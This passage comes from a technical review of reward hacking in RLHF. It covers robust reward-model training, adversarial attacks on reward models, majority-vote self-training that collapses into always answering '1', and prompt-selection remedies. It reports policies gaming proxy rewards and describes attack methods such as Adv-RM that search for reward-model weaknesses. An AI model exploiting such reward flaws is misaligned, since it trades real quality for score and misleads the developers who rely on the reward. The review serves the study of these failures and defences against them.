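If the longer answer wins 80% of comparisons, a reward model can predict 80% of them correctly by counting words, though the other 20% still provide some evidence against this shortcut. In the extreme case where $A$ always rises and falls with $S$, ordinary pairs cannot show which of the two the annotators cared about, because moving weight from $\beta_S$ to $\beta_A$ changes no prediction. The paper's first proposition assumes this extreme case. In the actual dataset, the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time.

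The shuffled pairs provide much stronger evidence. Each egg-and-tyre pair in the table appears twice, with opposite winners, so any rule that ignores the question is right exactly half the time. This holds for length, emojis and any other feature, including ones the developers have never noticed. The ties add further pressure. If $\Delta$ is the gap between two scores, the usual loss on a tied pair is

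$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when the gap is zero. A model that gives the longer answer an 80% chance of winning has a loss of 0.92 on a tie, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each answer an even chance.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on the enlarged dataset removes the causal effect of artefacts on the label. This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. One is that the rejected on-topic answer is still acceptable, since the rules rank it above every off-topic answer. They justify this by noting that a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. They also assume that no prompt-independent feature should affect the label, although safety arguably should.

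The argument also holds only if length has the same effect in every pair, as in the formula above. Otherwise, a reward model could first check whether each answer is on topic, then prefer the longer of two on-topic answers and treat two off-topic answers as equal. This rule fits every added label and still gets 80% of the original pairs right by counting words. It is like a policy that is honest only on the added tasks, so only experiments can show whether the reward model also learns to ignore length when both answers are on topic.

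### Evidence that the lesson carries over

In the most direct test, the researchers planted an artefact by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data, then trained one ordinary and one robust reward model. Next they sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and put the phrase in front of 5% to 50% of them at random, so that it was unrelated to quality. The robust model gave its top score to an answer with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. A second test with bold type and an emoji gave a similar result. All the candidates in these tests were answers to the right prompt, which is some evidence against the topic-first rule.

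The reward models also supplied training data for policies. Gemma 2 9B wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best and worst, and the policy was trained on these pairs with DPO. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to GPT-4's, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

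| Reward model used for DPO | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |

The 19-point gain in the length-controlled win rate shrinks to about 2 points without the length adjustment. Most of the improvement came from answers becoming much shorter while being preferred about as often. ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality but addresses no other artefact, achieved most of the length-controlled gain and a slightly higher MT-Bench score. RRM's advantage should be greatest for artefacts that nobody has thought to correct for, and these benchmarks hardly test that. Removing the ties made little difference.

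This experiment provides little evidence about long optimization. The reward model labelled a fixed set of answers, all written by the starting model, and the policy trained on them for at most two passes. The policy could not discover a new exploit, get rewarded for it and then use it more, as it could in reinforcement learning. The researchers also compared finished policies without tracking the true reward during training, so they could not have detected overoptimization.

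Choosing the best of many samples puts somewhat more pressure on the reward model. When the number of candidates rose from 8 to 64, the length-controlled win rate rose from 36.9% to 40.5% with the ordinary reward model and from 47.7% to 62.8% with RRM. This is encouraging, but the candidates came from an unchanged policy. Longer tests are informative because problems can develop late. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning on maths problems, a trusted score fell, to varying degrees, when policies trained against the baseline reward models.

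### Mixed effects on safety and reasoning

RRM raised average accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Two other teams have since trained their own versions. Lu and colleagues used 70,000 pairs from the same collection, and Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used a dataset of about 60,000. The table gives accuracy before and after adding RRM's pairs, for models built on Gemma 2 9B. A pairwise model reads two answers together and picks one, while a scoring model gives each answer its own number.

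| Test | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Xiong and colleagues, pairwise | 97.8 → 96.5 | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 | 80.6 → 84.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, scoring | 96.4 → 97.2 | 63.4 → 68.0 | 89.7 → 81.0 | 82.9 → 91.4 | 83.1 → 84.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, pairwise | 97.9 → 97.1 | 63.6 → 71.1 | 77.5 → 74.7 | 85.9 → 87.3 | 81.2 → 82.5 |
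| Srivastava and colleagues, scoring | 97.3 → 97.2 | 58.9 → 69.2 | 69.3 → 73.1 | 91.2 → 94.4 | 79.1 → 83.5 |

The average rose every time, by between 1.3 and 4.3 points, but Chat Hard is the only category that always improved. In the original experiment, Chat Hard accounts for nearly the whole gain because the changes in the other three categories almost cancel out. Chat Hard also resembles RRM's training data. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) took 419 pairs from Chat Hard for its benchmark and classified 226 of them as cases where the worse answer responds to a different prompt or instruction. Much of the improvement is therefore in a skill that the added pairs teach directly.

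Safety is the most worrying category. Safety scores fell in two of the four tests, and in a smaller 2-billion-parameter model that Lu and colleagues trained, they fell from 83.2% to 68.9%. The labelling rules may explain this. Suppose one answer to a question about making a weapon gives instructions, the other refuses, and annotators preferred the refusal. Under the egg question, the two answers tie. Under the weapon question, the instructions beat an irrelevant but harmless answer about eggs. They also beat a refusal shuffled in from another dangerous question, even though that refusal would have been a good reply. Liu, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe answers can beat or tie with safe ones. They suggest filtering the added pairs with a safety model, but did not test this.

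### Harder examples than random wrong prompts

A random answer from another prompt is usually easy for a reward model to reject. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to fool an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model with such answers on 128 prompts, and none succeeded. This suggests looking for examples closer to the reward model's weaknesses.

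Srivastava and colleagues, most of them also at Google DeepMind, had a language model write such examples in a method called Crome. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes that matter for quality, such as accuracy, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. Crome labels each better version the winner. To discourage the reward model from relying on superficial traits, Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, which is RRM's third rule. The researchers tested another kind of tie, in which Gemini rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content but keeps the worse answer's style. Both answers then fit the prompt and ideally differ only in superficial traits.

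With a pairwise Gemma 2 9B model, Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench, against 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. Its safety accuracy was 87.1%, about 12 points above RRM's. On reWordBench, which changes the wording or formatting of test items while largely preserving their meaning, Crome scored 72.7%, RRM 64.7% and ordinary training 60.0%. Every version with ties did better than the version with only the quality rewrites. Ties under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, and style-only ties worked best on reWordBench. Some of Crome's advantage comes from the model that writes the examples. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote them, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench was half as large.

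Crome's training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original, much like RRM's, but preparing it also required rewriting each answer many times. Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy against Crome, so there is no number of training steps to compare. Instead, they used it to choose the best of up to 32 samples. On harmful requests, as the number of samples rose from 2 to 32, the attack success rate rose from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome and from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM. Crome slowed the deterioration, but choosing from more samples made the answers less safe with every reward model they tested.

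Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, searched for weaknesses automatically. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy to write answers that one reward model, $R_1$, likes and another, $R_2$, dislikes:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt, and $C$ is large enough that an answer that fails to beat this average always earns less than one that does. The attacker responds to the right prompt, so the mismatch is between its answers and ordinary ones. The researchers added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data, each labeled as worse than an ordinary answer, then retrained the reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

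The attacks exposed faults in leading open reward models of the time. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts despite gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack had produced a worse answer with a higher score in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively.

### How long training lasted

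Unlike the RRM and Crome experiments, the Adv-RM experiment included reinforcement learning against the finished reward models. Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies and compared Adv-RM with ordinary reward model training, RRM and two ensembles. One ensemble used the mean score of several reward models, and the other subtracted a penalty for disagreement between them. With an ordinary reward model, policies peaked after about 50 steps in a simulated setting that used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, and after about 80 steps on real preference data.

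On the real data, policies trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. The researchers give no such figure for RRM or the ensembles. They call RRM "quite a strong baseline" but say that training with Adv-RM was much more stable. This comparison is the best available evidence that wrong-prompt pairs help under sustained optimization, although it comes from one small setup. RRM and Adv-RM could also be combined, since their added examples teach different things.

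Adv-RM mostly delayed the decline and raised the peak only slightly, so a developer with reliable human votes could get much of the benefit by stopping an ordinary run before the decline. Adv-RM also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another.

The experiment also showed a weakness of penalizing disagreement between reward models. For ordinary answers, the gap between two models' scores had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05), so penalizing it mainly adds noise, but for the attacker's answers the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore more useful for finding bad examples than for adjusting every score. Like an ensemble, Adv-RM misses faults that all its reward models share.

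### Errors that remain

REWARDHACKBENCH, a benchmark built by Liu, Bo and colleagues, contains 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, covering 13 kinds of flaw. Lawyers and law students helped write or check the legal examples, in which the two answers are about equally long. The researchers tested eight open reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, but results for particular flaws varied far more.

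| Flaw in the worse answer | Lowest model | Highest model | Mean of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a similar but different prompt | 44.8% | 90.3% | 66.5% |
| Follows an altered instruction | 43.5% | 95.7% | 67.7% |
| Cites made-up legal sources | 33.9% | 98.4% | 76.8% |
| Omits part of a legal test | 45.7% | 78.6% | 62.0% |
| Drops appropriate caveats | 21.4% | 77.1% | 60.0% |
| States factual errors confidently | 61.7% | 80.9% | 71.8% |

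The first two rows are the off-topic category, and five of the eight models scored below 70% on both. Larger models did not always score higher. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 64.9% and 68.5%, while one with 3 billion scored 85.8% and 93.5%. The off-topic answers are near misses, such as explaining how to fry an egg when someone asked how to boil one. Random shuffling rarely produces such pairs in a large dataset, so RRM might help more with these cases if developers drew the mismatched answers from similar prompts. These results cover only open models and involve no policy training, so they do not show how often a policy would exploit each fault.

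Wrong prompts help much less with the other four rows. Suppose an answer gives 25 minutes as the time for a soft-boiled egg. Because it is on topic, it is preferred to every answer about tyres under the egg question, and it ties with every other answer about eggs under the tyre question. None of the added pairs indicates that 25 minutes is wrong. The reward model can learn that only from the original comparisons, and only if the annotators noticed the error. A method by Lu and colleagues adjusts reward-model training according to how well the prompt can be reconstructed from each answer. They identify a similar limit, which is that the method may favour answers that are relevant but false.

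Targeted examples can help correct some of these faults, but ordinary fine-tuning may use the examples inefficiently. Liu, Bo and colleagues used 157 legal training pairs to find directions in each reward model's internal representation that made flawed answers score higher, then removed those directions from the final scoring step. On each model's weakest legal categories, accuracy rose by an average of 21.1 points, 13.7 more than with the better of two fine-tuning runs on the same pairs mixed with general data. The edit did not reliably improve accuracy on off-topic answers, which fell from 66.8% to 63.7% in the 20-billion-parameter model.

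## Training runs that keep only some of the prompts

Developers who cannot fix a faulty proxy can still choose which prompts the policy trains on when optimizing it. The mismatch is then between the mix of prompts used in training and the mix they care about. Two teams that tried this seem to give opposite advice, because one kept the easiest prompts and the other kept those with the lowest scores.

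### A reward for agreeing with oneself

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained models on maths problems with a majority-vote reward as the proxy. The policy wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned 1 point if its final answer was the most common one and 0 otherwise. They used the answer key only to measure the true reward.

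Suppose that 13 of the 32 solutions end in "12", ten end in "15" and the rest are scattered. The 13 solutions earn a point each, whether or not 12 is correct. Training then makes 12 more common, which makes it more likely to win the next vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe this process with the tilted distribution that solves the KL-penalised objective. If the winning answer has probability $p$, the best policy for that round gives it

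$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, an answer with a 40% share rises to 64%. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the share rises to 83% in the next round and 93% in the one after. Real updates produce only part of this increase. The process helps when the first vote is right, and a vote is right more often than a single solution.

However, the reward does not depend on whether the answer fits the problem. A policy that answers "1" to every problem gets the maximum reward, because all 32 solutions agree. Solving every problem correctly could earn no more, and always answering "1" may be much easier to learn.

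Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on the 17,398 problems in the DAPO dataset. With 16 problems per step, one pass takes about 1,090 steps. Accuracy on three held-out competition sets roughly doubled, peaking between steps 400 and 600. The peak was about three quarters of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed, while the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by "1". A 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same failure on DAPO and on MATH, an easier dataset. In one example, the model reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer.

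The run already had a KL penalty, but with $\beta = 0.001$ it was very weak. Suppose the reference model answers "1" to some problem once in a million attempts. Switching to "1" every time adds about $\log(1{,}000{,}000) = 13.8$ to the divergence, which lowers the reward by only 0.014 points, while full agreement can raise it by most of a point. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) adds that the penalty accumulates over every word that changes, so the hack with the smallest penalty leaves the reasoning alone and changes only the final answer. The correct reasoning that ended in "0" fits this account.

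He et al. varied the KL penalty, the sampling temperature, the batch size and the number of solutions for five kinds of self-generated reward. Training eventually collapsed under nearly every setting, and the most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) likewise finds no theoretical reason to expect the usual small KL penalty to prevent collapse.

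### Easy prompts, early stopping and fixed labels

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO. To select prompts, they had the starting model solve each problem 32 times and kept the easiest third, about 5,800 problems. They ranked the problems either by how often the model was right, which requires the answer key, or by how many solutions gave the most common answer, which doesn't. For early stopping, they held out 1% of the problems with their answers. The third remedy changed the proxy instead of the prompts. They took a majority vote of the starting model's answers to each problem once and used the results as targets throughout training, so the policy could not get more reward by agreeing on a new answer.

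| Remedy | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest third, ranked by accuracy | Answer key; 32 solutions per problem | No collapse in three passes; accuracy close to that of answer-key training on all of DAPO |
| Easiest third, ranked by agreement | 32 solutions per problem | Much the same |
| Early stopping | Answers to about 174 problems | Keeps accuracy near its peak; training ends there |
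| Fixed labels from the starting model | One round of voting | Much more stable; accuracy comparable to that of ordinary majority-vote training |

Early stopping was the simplest remedy, and it worked because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the held-out sets. Selecting prompts by agreement did better in this experiment, because training could continue past that step without any labels.

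Shafayat and colleagues write both that the easy subsets prevent reward hacking and that they delay it. "Delay" is the safer reading, because the subset run lasted only about twice as long as the full run took to peak. Its three passes over a third of the problems took as many steps as one pass over all of them. The researchers acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse.

The researchers also suggest, less favorably, that the policy probably stayed stable and didn't learn to hack because it had so little left to learn from. On the easy third, the proxy reward quickly levelled off at around 0.9. The update compares each solution's reward with the average of the others, so a problem contributes nothing when all 32 solutions get the same reward. The policy had still improved a great deal by the time the reward levelled off, so selecting easy problems did more than stop training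 early.

Fixed labels are stable, but training on them can be less effective. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that labels from a frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the update that an answer key would have. *Co-rewarding* uses labels from a slowly updated copy of the policy, a compromise between frozen and fresh labels, and reports that updating the copy is essential for label quality.

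### Why a few problems can be safe

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the 30 problems of one competition and tested the model on the same problems, again without the answer key. Accuracy did not collapse. For nearly every problem, the model settled on a single answer, so the votes became unanimous and the updates shrank.

He and colleagues tested the effect of training set size by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 600 steps on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. Across three random seeds for each size, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did. The policy also stayed closer to the starting model when it trained on fewer problems.

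Size cannot explain why the easy third of DAPO was stable, since 5,800 problems is far above the danger level in these experiments. But a theory of the size effect also suggests why easy problems help. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, considers $N$ problems with two possible answers each. The number $z_i$ measures how strongly the policy leans towards one answer to problem $i$. Part of this leaning is specific to the problem, and part is shared by all of them, such as a general tendency to answer "1". On average, training changes it at the rate

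$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared part, $F$ is the push from the vote, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. With three solutions per vote, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. Adding problems shrinks the first term, because each problem receives only $1/N$ of the training, but it doesn't shrink the second, because every problem contributes to the shared part.

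If half the problems lean each way, the average push is zero. A small chance imbalance will grow, however, as long as the problems are undecided, with $p$ between 21% and 79%. Adding problems slows the rate at which each one becomes decided, which gives the imbalance more time to take over. Ding derives the number of problems at which this happens:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]},$$

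where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $F(a)$ is the push at the start, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest possible push. If the policy starts with a 60–40 preference on each problem, $F(a)$ is 0.048 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.70. With a 75–25 preference, these are 0.094 and 0.026, so the critical number is about 27 times larger, other things being equal. Above 79%, the imbalance shrinks from the start and no number of problems causes a collapse.

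In this theory, problems with high vote agreement are safer even if the votes are wrong. Ding tested the mechanism in a small neural network trained on its own votes. Removing the shared part prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's predictions of whether individual runs would collapse were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Confidence at the start also doesn't guarantee safety in a real network, because training changes how strongly problems affect one another.

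### Keeping the prompts with the lowest scores

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the opposite selection in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The ByteDance team trained models with about 25 and 150 billion parameters on general tasks, including maths, coding and creative writing. When they added five million new prompts to their original one million, the smaller model did no better. Its test score peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

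Their main proxy was a reward model that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. A score of 0.5 means the two are equally good, and a higher score means the policy's answer is better. For maths and other reasoning tasks, the reference is a known solution. For other tasks, another reward model picks the best of several answers generated by the model before reinforcement learning.

Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which is suspicious when the references are meant to be excellent. Shen and colleagues inspected the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were hacks and were worse than the references. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores, so they kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, roughly half a million, and added these to the original million. They adjusted the scores within each subject area to make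 prompts from different areas comparable. They call this selection Pre-PPO, after the training algorithm that follows it.

The main experiment combined this selection with training on coding and maths prompts first, because tests and known solutions make their rewards harder to exploit.

| Model and test | Original million prompts | Selected prompts, coding and maths first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 billion parameters, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 |
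| 25 billion parameters, harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| 150 billion parameters, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| 150 billion parameters, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| 150 billion parameters, human ratings | 64.4 | 67.6 |

Selection alone raised the larger model's score on the harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1, which is most of the gain on that set. The gains are modest but consistent, and the overall difference in human ratings is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.01$). Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% gave worse results, which suggests the extra prompts did harm.

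The evidence that selection reduced hacking is indirect, because the researchers did not report how often the finished models hacked. In the smaller model, selection made little difference for the first 2,000 steps. The run with selected prompts then kept improving until step 4,000, while the ordinary run levelled off. This could be because the selected prompts were harder to exploit, or because they were more difficult and so left the model more to learn.

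### Whether both teams kept the reliable prompts

The two selections conflict only if a high score means the same thing under both proxies. A majority vote is most often right on problems with high initial agreement, and *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that the accuracy of majority answers drops sharply when the majority is small. Under ByteDance's reward model, an unusually high score was often a sign of hacking. So each team may have kept the prompts on which its own proxy was most reliable.

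One of ByteDance's follow-up tests supports this explanation. The selection had excluded some high-scoring maths and logic prompts, and restoring them slightly improved overall performance. The reward model could compare answers to these prompts with known solutions, so their high scores were more trustworthy and there was less reason to exclude them.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests the explanation more directly for majority votes. The researchers used an answer key to find the problems where the vote was wrong and gave them little or no weight in training, which substantially reduced the collapse. However, a small Phi model still tended to collapse without a KL constraint, so wrong votes cannot be the whole cause. Wrong votes are also more common when the model is undecided, so removing them also removes many of the problems that are dangerous under Ding's theory. Training on thousands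 of problems where the model is confidently wrong would help separate the two explanations.

The clearest evidence against a simple reliability explanation comes from He and colleagues, who trained on 32 problems where nearly every majority answer was wrong and still improved accuracy on a separate competition set.

Wilson and colleagues explain how training can tolerate so many errors. Suppose a scorer marks each answer right or wrong but reverses its verdict at random with probability $\varepsilon$. An answer that deserves reward $r$ then receives, on average,

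$$(1-\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r.$$

The update subtracts the average reward for the prompt, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$ and leaves the correct update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of verdicts reversed, training takes smaller steps but still moves in the right direction on average.

Errors that follow a rule do not cancel in this way. Wilson and colleagues used the same answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to compute the updates that different rewards would produce, then measured the cosine similarity between each update and the one from an answer key. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means training on that reward would tend to undo what the model would learn from the key.

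| Reward | Answers scored wrongly | Estimated cosine with answer-key update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer key, reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key, reversed according to length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Answer key, reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Answer key, reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push the estimate above 1. The length rule reversed the verdict on the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. It did more damage at a 10% error rate than random reversals did at 20%.

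At the start of training, wrong votes behave like random reversals because each wrong answer is specific to its problem. In the first batch for a 4-billion-parameter model, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. These runs lasted only 20 steps, so they provide little evidence about the collapse. Once a policy becomes more likely to answer "1" on every problem, its errors are no longer specific to each problem.

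This suggests a better version of the reliability explanation: the prompts to remove are those whose errors reward the same bad behaviour. This version fits the ByteDance case well, because Shen and colleagues describe the hacks there as syntactic patterns that raise the score without improving the answer, and such patterns can work on many prompts. It is also consistent with He and colleagues' 32 wrongly labelled problems. But a standard reward model in Wilson and colleagues' comparison had a cosine of 0.98, only slightly below 1. If shared errors explain the decline under such rewards, the damage probably builds up over many steps or grows as the policy changes.

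In policy filtration, an earlier method (2024), the policy answers all the prompts, and before each update developers drop the individual answers whose rewards are likely to be unreliable. Shen and colleagues cite filtering noisy answers as a way to make training more efficient and improve its results.

### Choosing prompts by what the model can learn

Developers also select prompts for reasons that have little to do with reward hacking. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters. In most stages of reinforcement learning, the team dropped prompts that the policy solved more than 80% of the time and those it never solved. This filter would have discarded many of the problems that Shafayat and colleagues kept.

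Amazon's early stages used answer keys, programs and tests, which are fairly reliable on both easy and hard prompts. Selecting prompts therefore mainly saves effort. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from comparing them.

One of the filters does bear on reliability. For reasoning and coding tasks, the team also removed prompts on which GPT-OSS-120B, a strong outside model, never earned reward. Some of these tasks are too hard, but others have a wrong answer key or broken tests. If no honest solution can pass, a hack may be the only way to earn reward.

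The team also used reliability to decide when to train on each kind of prompt. Stages with easily exploited rewards came late, to limit how long the policy trained against them. The last stage used a judge's preferences on open-ended requests. Instruction-following also used a judge but came earlier, because the model was already close to the desired behaviour. Chang and colleagues saw no serious hacking in the instruction-following stage.

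The last stage raised the win rate on a benchmark of hard requests from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, but lowered the score on Seal-0, a test of answering questions with web search, from 54.0 to 51.4. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, fell from 67.8 after the coding-agent stage to 65.6 in the finished model. These drops are small and could be noise, since repeated runs of one maths test on the same model differed by 4.6 points. Other abilities improved after their own stages had ended. Chang and colleagues note that the order does not protect earlier gains, because each stage changes the same network. They did not train a comparison model with the stages in another order, so the results do not show how much hacking the order prevented.

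### The price of leaving prompts out

The most obvious drawback is that training can miss whole types of prompt. Liu, Lu and colleagues' guarantee for preference training does not apply to types that developers leave out, and selecting prompts by score can remove a type unintentionally. ByteDance's adjustment within subject areas reduces this risk. With selection alone, the larger model still lost 0.4 points on instruction-following and 0.7 on understanding context, though neither loss was statistically significant.

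Selection also takes work before training starts. Ranking the DAPO prompts required generating about 557,000 solutions, and ranking them by accuracy also required the whole answer key. A developer who has that key could train on it instead. ByteDance collected five million prompts and discarded 90% of them after a full training run revealed the problem. It saved some computing time by ranking the prompts with the smaller model and reusing that selection for the larger one, where the selection still helped. Amazon's team repeated the selection throughout the reasoning stage of training and generated answers to about four times as many prompts as it needed.

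Keeping only easy prompts gives the model less practice on the problems it most needs to learn. This did not noticeably hurt accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' runs, but those runs were short. Amazon's approach addresses the problem by rechecking prompts during training, so a prompt the model could not solve at first can return once the model solves it occasionally. Rechecking would be risky with majority votes, because agreement is a useful guide to correctness only before the policy has trained on it. A policy that answers "1" to every problem has perfect agreement, so a new ranking would classify every problem as easy.

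## Adding outside examples to reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from its own answers, whichever prompts developers choose. Developers can also mix in examples that the policy did not write, so that each update both reinforces the policy's high-scoring answers and trains it to imitate the outside examples. The added examples are mismatched with the policy's current outputs, but in most studies they are close to the target distribution.

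### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

An early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at some things it could already do, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. They responded by mixing GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, which then maximised

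$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big].$$

The first part is the usual reward minus a KL penalty, measured against a model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The second part, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter model when each prompt includes a few worked examples.

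| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA (true answers) | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |

A stronger KL penalty did not fix the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its default in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the performance losses on SQuAD and DROP remained even though the reward had dropped significantly. One likely reason is that the penalty covers only answers to the prompts used in training. If few customers ask for translations, the policy can get worse at French with little increase in the penalty.

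These benchmarks measure skills the model had before reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not measure reward hacking. They relied on the KL penalty to limit overoptimization, and one of their tests suggests that pretraining text could not replace it. Human ratings were poor when they trained with pretraining text but no KL penalty, and best when the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, was around 0.01 to 0.02.

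Pretraining text resembles neither the policy's outputs nor the target, since most web pages are not helpful answers to instructions. Adding it hardly changed which model human judges preferred, but it doubled the training time and made answers less truthful on TruthfulQA at all three model sizes. In the smallest model, the share of true answers fell from 55% to 30%.

### Imitating preferred answers

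Liu, Lu and colleagues used examples much closer to the target when they combined DPO with a supervised loss on preferred answers. The gains over DPO alone were small. MT-Bench scores rose from 7.28 to 7.38 for one family of models and from 7.69 to 7.92 for the other. On AlpacaEval 2, the first family's raw win rate rose by 3.7 points but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 2.1, so some of the gain may come from longer answers.

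Like the RRM experiments, these experiments used DPO on a fixed set of answers, so the policy could not discover an exploit during training and have it reinforced. Testing a defence against this kind of reward hacking requires a policy that generates its own training data.

### Why a KL penalty can miss bad videos

The largest such test comes from video generation. Ye, Zheng and colleagues at Stanford, NVIDIA and Tsinghua University introduced DDRL in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025). DDRL trains the policy to imitate real videos while also training it on videos it generates. NVIDIA has used the method on its released Cosmos2.5 video models.

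A diffusion model makes a video by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Reinforcement learning treats each step as an action, and a reward model scores the finished video. The usual KL penalty compares the noise that the policy predicts at each step with the noise that the reference model predicts. Apart from weights, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim\text{policy}}\sum_t\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\big\|^2,$$

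where $x_t$ is a half-finished video made by the policy.

Ye and colleagues argue that the penalty goes wrong when training for higher reward makes the policy's half-finished videos unlike anything in the reference model's training data. The reference model's predictions are unreliable for such videos, so matching them doesn't mean a video is good. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large shift over the whole sequence.

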